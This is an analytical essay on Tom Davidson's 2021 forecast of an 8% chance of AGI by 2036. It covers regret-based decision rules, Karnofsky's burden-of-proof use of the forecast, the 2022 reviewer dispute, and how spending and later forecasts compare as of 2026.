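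Halpern and Leung set out the ingredients of the decision rule in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015). One applies it as follows:

1. For each act and each way the world might be, find the regret, which is the payoff of the best available act minus the payoff of this one.
2. For each measure, average the act's regrets using that measure's probabilities.
3. Multiply each average by the measure's weight, and note the largest result for each act.
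4. Choose the act whose largest result is smallest.

If there is only one probability measure, this rule gives the same choice as maximizing expected utility, because the act with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected regret. The two rules therefore converge if the evidence eventually puts all the weight on one measure.

In his reply, Davidson worked through an example about whether to invest in AI safety research.

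| | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Do not invest | 1 | 1 |

Five measures have equal weight. AGI is certainly near under one of them and certainly far under the other four. The expected utility of investing is 1/5 × 3 = 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises expected utility does not invest.

We can leave out the equal weights when applying the regret rule. If AGI is far, investing yields 0 instead of 1, a regret of 1. If AGI is near, not investing yields 1 instead of 3, a regret of 2. Neither act has any regret in the other case. The largest regret is therefore 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so the rule favours investing. Davidson concludes that this rule may be more likely to recommend preparing for AGI, because it guards against the worst case.

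The result depends on how one counts the measures, however. The four "far" measures are identical, so one could merge them into a single measure with a weight of 4/5 and leave 1/5 for "near". The expected utilities are still 3/5 and 1, but the largest weighted regret is now 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for investing and 1/5 × 2 = 0.4 for not investing, so the regret rule now favours not investing. The two decision rules disagree in Davidson's example only because it splits one opinion into four. After the merger, they agree whatever the weights are, since both favour investing only if "near" has more than a third of the total.

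Halpern and Leung can avoid this, because their weights are not shares of a total. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), a longer version of the 2012 paper, every weight lies between 0 and 1, and at least one measure has a weight of 1. If the weights express credibility on this scale, repeating a measure changes nothing. "Near" and "far" then both get a weight of 1, and the rule favours investing after all.

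The weights in Davidson's hyperprior add up to 1, so anyone applying the regret rule to his forecast would first have to decide how to convert them. For instance, he includes three update rules based on computation, with initial weights of 5%, 10% and 15%. Replacing them with one combined rule weighted 30% would leave his 8% forecast unchanged but could change which act has the smallest weighted regret.

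Regret also depends on which options are available, as *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* acknowledges. Suppose Davidson's example had a third option that pays 0 if AGI is near and 3 if it is far. With the original five measures, the largest regret becomes 3 for investing, 2 for not investing and 3 for the new option. Adding the third option makes the rule favour not investing, even though the rule doesn't recommend the third option itself.

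Davidson accepted that merging the measures is appropriate only for someone who intends to maximise expected utility. He kept the method because he often finds it easier and more persuasive to start with the simplest and most standard version of an analysis. To compare decision rules, he would also have had to consider what people could do about AGI and how valuable each action would be if AGI arrived at various times. That would have been a much more ambitious report, and he left it for further work.

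## How were the estimates received, and how do they look in 2026?

Halpern called the draft the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will be developed. When asked whether another range or central estimate would have been more appropriate, he didn't offer one. He said 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but this was faint praise, because he distrusted all single estimates here and would not have bet on this one. Hájek and Strasser objected to the precision of 7.3%, but their objection would apply equally to 3.1% or 15.4%.

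Hanson was harsher. He feared that for this application the framework "abstracts too much from important details", and he trusted it least on early arrival dates, which the forecast for 2036 depends on. If the true distribution starts low and peaks later, as in his example, then the 8% estimate is too high.

### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Within months of publication, Davidson's forecast became part of a public argument. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asked how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before anyone should take it seriously. By transformative AI he mainly meant systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, an ability he considered part of AGI. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

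Many people find such numbers too wild. Karnofsky suggested that they usually have some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very improbable. Someone who says their startup will be the next Google, for example, has to explain why it differs from the many startups that were not. For AI, the equivalent is that researchers have tried for decades and failed. Karnofsky answered this with Davidson's central estimates of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. They were lower than his own but "not much lower", so he concluded that there was no enormous burden of proof.

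Karnofsky didn't calculate how large the burden was, but we can with Bayes's rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The last column below gives the multiplier needed to get from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's.

| AI arrives by | Davidson | Karnofsky | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
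| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

For 2036 the burden is tiny. For the later dates, "not much lower" is generous, though a multiplier of seven or eight is hardly prohibitive. But the 2036 result depends heavily on the starting probability. The multiplier is 11 from Davidson's low-end 1%, and 22 from the 0.5% that a humped curve gave in the earlier illustration of Hanson's point. So Hanson's objection bears directly on Karnofsky's use of the forecast.

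Karnofsky also thought the argument held if one started counting much earlier than 1956. He argued that even if humanity has been implicitly trying to build AGI for 10,000 years, the coming decades will contain a large part of all the research and computation ever devoted to it. Davidson had tested start-times as early as 5000 BC, giving ancient years less weight because technology advanced slowly then. This lowered his higher estimates for 2036 towards 5%, but not much below it.

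A second essay that year, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, summarised the whole case and listed Davidson's work in a table under "burden of proof". The two sources it listed separately as probability estimates were a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20% by 2036, and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which compared the computation needed to train AI with that of the human brain and gave more than 10%. Refuting Davidson would therefore have removed one reply to sceptics without refuting either estimate.

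In the same essay, Karnofsky said that academics working on uncertainty and probability had reviewed Davidson's report. He acknowledged that some reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports contained significant disagreements, but said that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature. This is true, but there was hardly a consensus to contradict, since Karnofsky himself observed that no field of experts on AI forecasting existed. A team that looked for weaknesses in his essay in 2022 judged the reviewers credible without analysing their reviews.

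### The 2022 dispute

Later in 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, held a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should bother to enter when expert criticism of the reports behind those views had already changed so little. The blogger read all three reviews of Davidson's forecast as strongly negative, meaning that someone who agreed with them would not use the forecast's reasoning to make decisions in the way Karnofsky advocated.

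One reply is evidently by Davidson, since its writer mentions having answered each review. He denied that the quotations showed Hájek and Strasser or Halpern to be strongly negative. He said the quotations concerned precision and the use of a single probability measure, not whether the estimate was too high or too low. He also pointed out that nostalgebraist had left out Halpern's compliment about the most serious attempt. He did not make the same defence against Hanson's review.

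Greg Colbourn, who thought the Future Fund's probabilities were too low, replied that the reviewers criticised the model without giving different answers. A third commenter, whose name is missing from the surviving text of the reply, quoted Colbourn approvingly and thought nostalgebraist had overclaimed.

nostalgebraist's test is a good one, but the reviews fare differently on it. Someone persuaded by Hájek and Strasser could go on using the forecast much as Karnofsky did, with a wider range and no decimal place, because his argument needs only that the probability not be minute. Someone persuaded by Hanson could not, since he doubted that a model of this kind can produce a trustworthy number for so early a date.

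Halpern wanted a set of weighted probabilities and a different decision rule, which in some versions of Davidson's example favours more investment in AI safety than the standard rule does. His objection therefore isn't a reason to ignore AGI. But he also said that he wouldn't bet money on the conclusions, and a grant-maker that relies on a forecast is doing something close to betting money on it.

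Colbourn's reply was fair as an answer to the Future Fund, which wanted to know whether its probabilities should change. It is weaker as a defence of Davidson's method, because a reviewer can show that a method is unreliable without supplying the right estimate.

Part of nostalgebraist's question also went unanswered. In his replies to the reviews, Davidson explained why he kept his method, but not why Karnofsky, after commissioning reviews of several reports, believed more strongly than before that this could be the most important century in history.

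### Epoch AI and the light bulb

Epoch AI took a more sympathetic view in its 2022 explainer, and covered the forecast again in a 2023 review of the literature on timelines. The explainer gives the combined forecast as about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. It puts the date by which the probability reaches 10% at about 2044, and the median somewhere after 2100. It concludes that AGI this century is at least plausible and that the failures so far are not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. (It also says that Davidson gives each of the three trial definitions a third of the weight. He gives each 30% and keeps 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible.)

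The commenter who dismissed the whole approach as useless, including the idea of a first-trial probability, argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and that the chance rises steeply only once the prerequisites are in place. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament looked very much like a series of draws from an urn, because Edison tried thousands of plant materials, each with no better chance than the one before, until one worked.

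The commenter replied that this search was only the short last part of a much longer effort. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Short-lived, expensive electric lights existed by the early nineteenth century, and there were dozens of working designs by the time Edison began.

Both have a point. Repeated trials describe the final stretch well but not the centuries before it. How well they describe AGI research therefore depends on whether the field has reached that stretch, which Davidson's imaginary forecaster cannot know.

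### Spending and researchers since 2021

The forecaster does receive annual figures for computation and researchers. Davidson assumed in his central case that spending on computation for the largest system would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay there. He called this conservative because the value of AGI would give companies a strong incentive to spend more.

Davidson's central spending assumption now looks very conservative. *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. This was a prediction, not a report of what anyone had spent on one system, but the amount is much closer to Davidson's high-end assumption of $100 billion than to his central one.

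An underestimate here has a limited effect. If a 20% increase in computation counts as one trial, a tenfold increase in spending adds only about 13 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those trials can raise the chance of AGI by 2036 by at most four percentage points. The versions based on the brain work differently and may be more sensitive to spending. Davidson's high-end case, which allows the full $100 billion and makes several other inputs more favourable, gives only 18%.

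The number of researchers is becoming a poorer measure of research effort as AI systems take over some of the work. But here too, the estimate rises slowly as the assumed growth in effort increases. If effort had grown at 11% a year until 2020 and then at 21%, the highest rate in any of Davidson's sources, the researcher-based estimate for 2036 would have been about 15% instead of 8.5%.

### Five more years without AGI

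Meanwhile the failures have continued. By the end of 2025 there had been 69 failed calendar years, which leaves eleven in which AGI could arrive by the end of 2036. The central calendar-year estimate becomes

1 − 368/379 ≈ 2.9%

compared with 4.2% at the start of 2021. Almost all of this fall comes from the shorter period. A forecaster who learned nothing from the five extra failures would give eleven years a chance of 11/374, which also rounds to 2.9%. Davidson's combined estimate falls further, from 8.0% to 4.6%, as he had calculated in advance.

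Forecasters who look at AI systems have moved in the opposite direction. In late 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of promoting and funding work on the basis of timelines that were far too long. His main example was Cotra's report, whose median was about thirty years away. A commenter recalled Davidson's forecast as implying a much later date than Cotra's.

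An unsigned reply in the same discussion is evidently Karnofsky's, since its writer had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. He now puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, "indeed by 2031 or so". Going from Davidson's updated 4.6% to 50% means multiplying the odds by about 21, compared with 1.3 for Karnofsky's estimate in 2021. He now relies overwhelmingly on evidence that Davidson's forecaster never sees.

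He also defended the earlier decisions. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to justify urgent action, and that good decisions don't always require good predictions. Another commenter quoted his 2016 post, in which he said that a probability above 10% was important to giving AI such high priority. That figure gives a rough threshold for decisions, which partly provides the discussion Halpern had found lacking. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% includes values above and below this threshold.

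By December 2021 Davidson had also moved on, building a spreadsheet model of how growing computation and partial automation by AI would speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy published the finished report on the model about two months after ChatGPT's release. A participant in the 2025 discussion remembered the report's timelines as significantly shorter than those in Cotra's.

The same participant named Cotra's line of work and METR's research on time horizons as the main influences on their own view of timelines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months on its largely software-based tasks.

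Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had for years put the chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. Amodei thought in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines, with a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

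None of these quantities is pr(AGI by 2036). Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is less demanding than doing virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. METR's measure doesn't cover most kinds of work, and it allows for failure on half the attempts. Neither requires, as Davidson does, that the system cost no more than a person.

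Full automation may be a higher bar, because it can depend on businesses and governments adopting AI as well as on what AI can do. In *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AGI will spread through society within ten years of its arrival. Someone who shared both this view and Erdil's median could expect AGI in about 2035 without contradiction.

### Why nobody can score the 8% yet

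Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 has ten years left to run, and a rise in other people's forecasts can't settle whether it was good. Even the eventual outcome will be only weak evidence. Compared with Davidson, someone who said 50% in 2021 will have given the actual outcome about six times the probability if AGI arrives in time, and a little over half the probability if it doesn't. The outcome will hardly help distinguish Davidson's 8% from Karnofsky's 10%.

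The 8% is also the estimate of Davidson's isolated forecaster. If AGI arrives in 2030, this forecaster will be surprised but may still have reasoned well. Its arrival would show everyone else that the evidence the forecaster never saw mattered a great deal.

A better test would use many technologies. One reader suggested applying the same prior to defeating ageing, reading minds and fully immersive virtual reality, and Davidson agreed that the framework could be used in this way. Someone would have to list research goals that looked ambitious fifty years ago, without knowing which had succeeded. If Davidson's minimum of 5% in fifty years is right, at least about five in every hundred of those goals should have been achieved by now.
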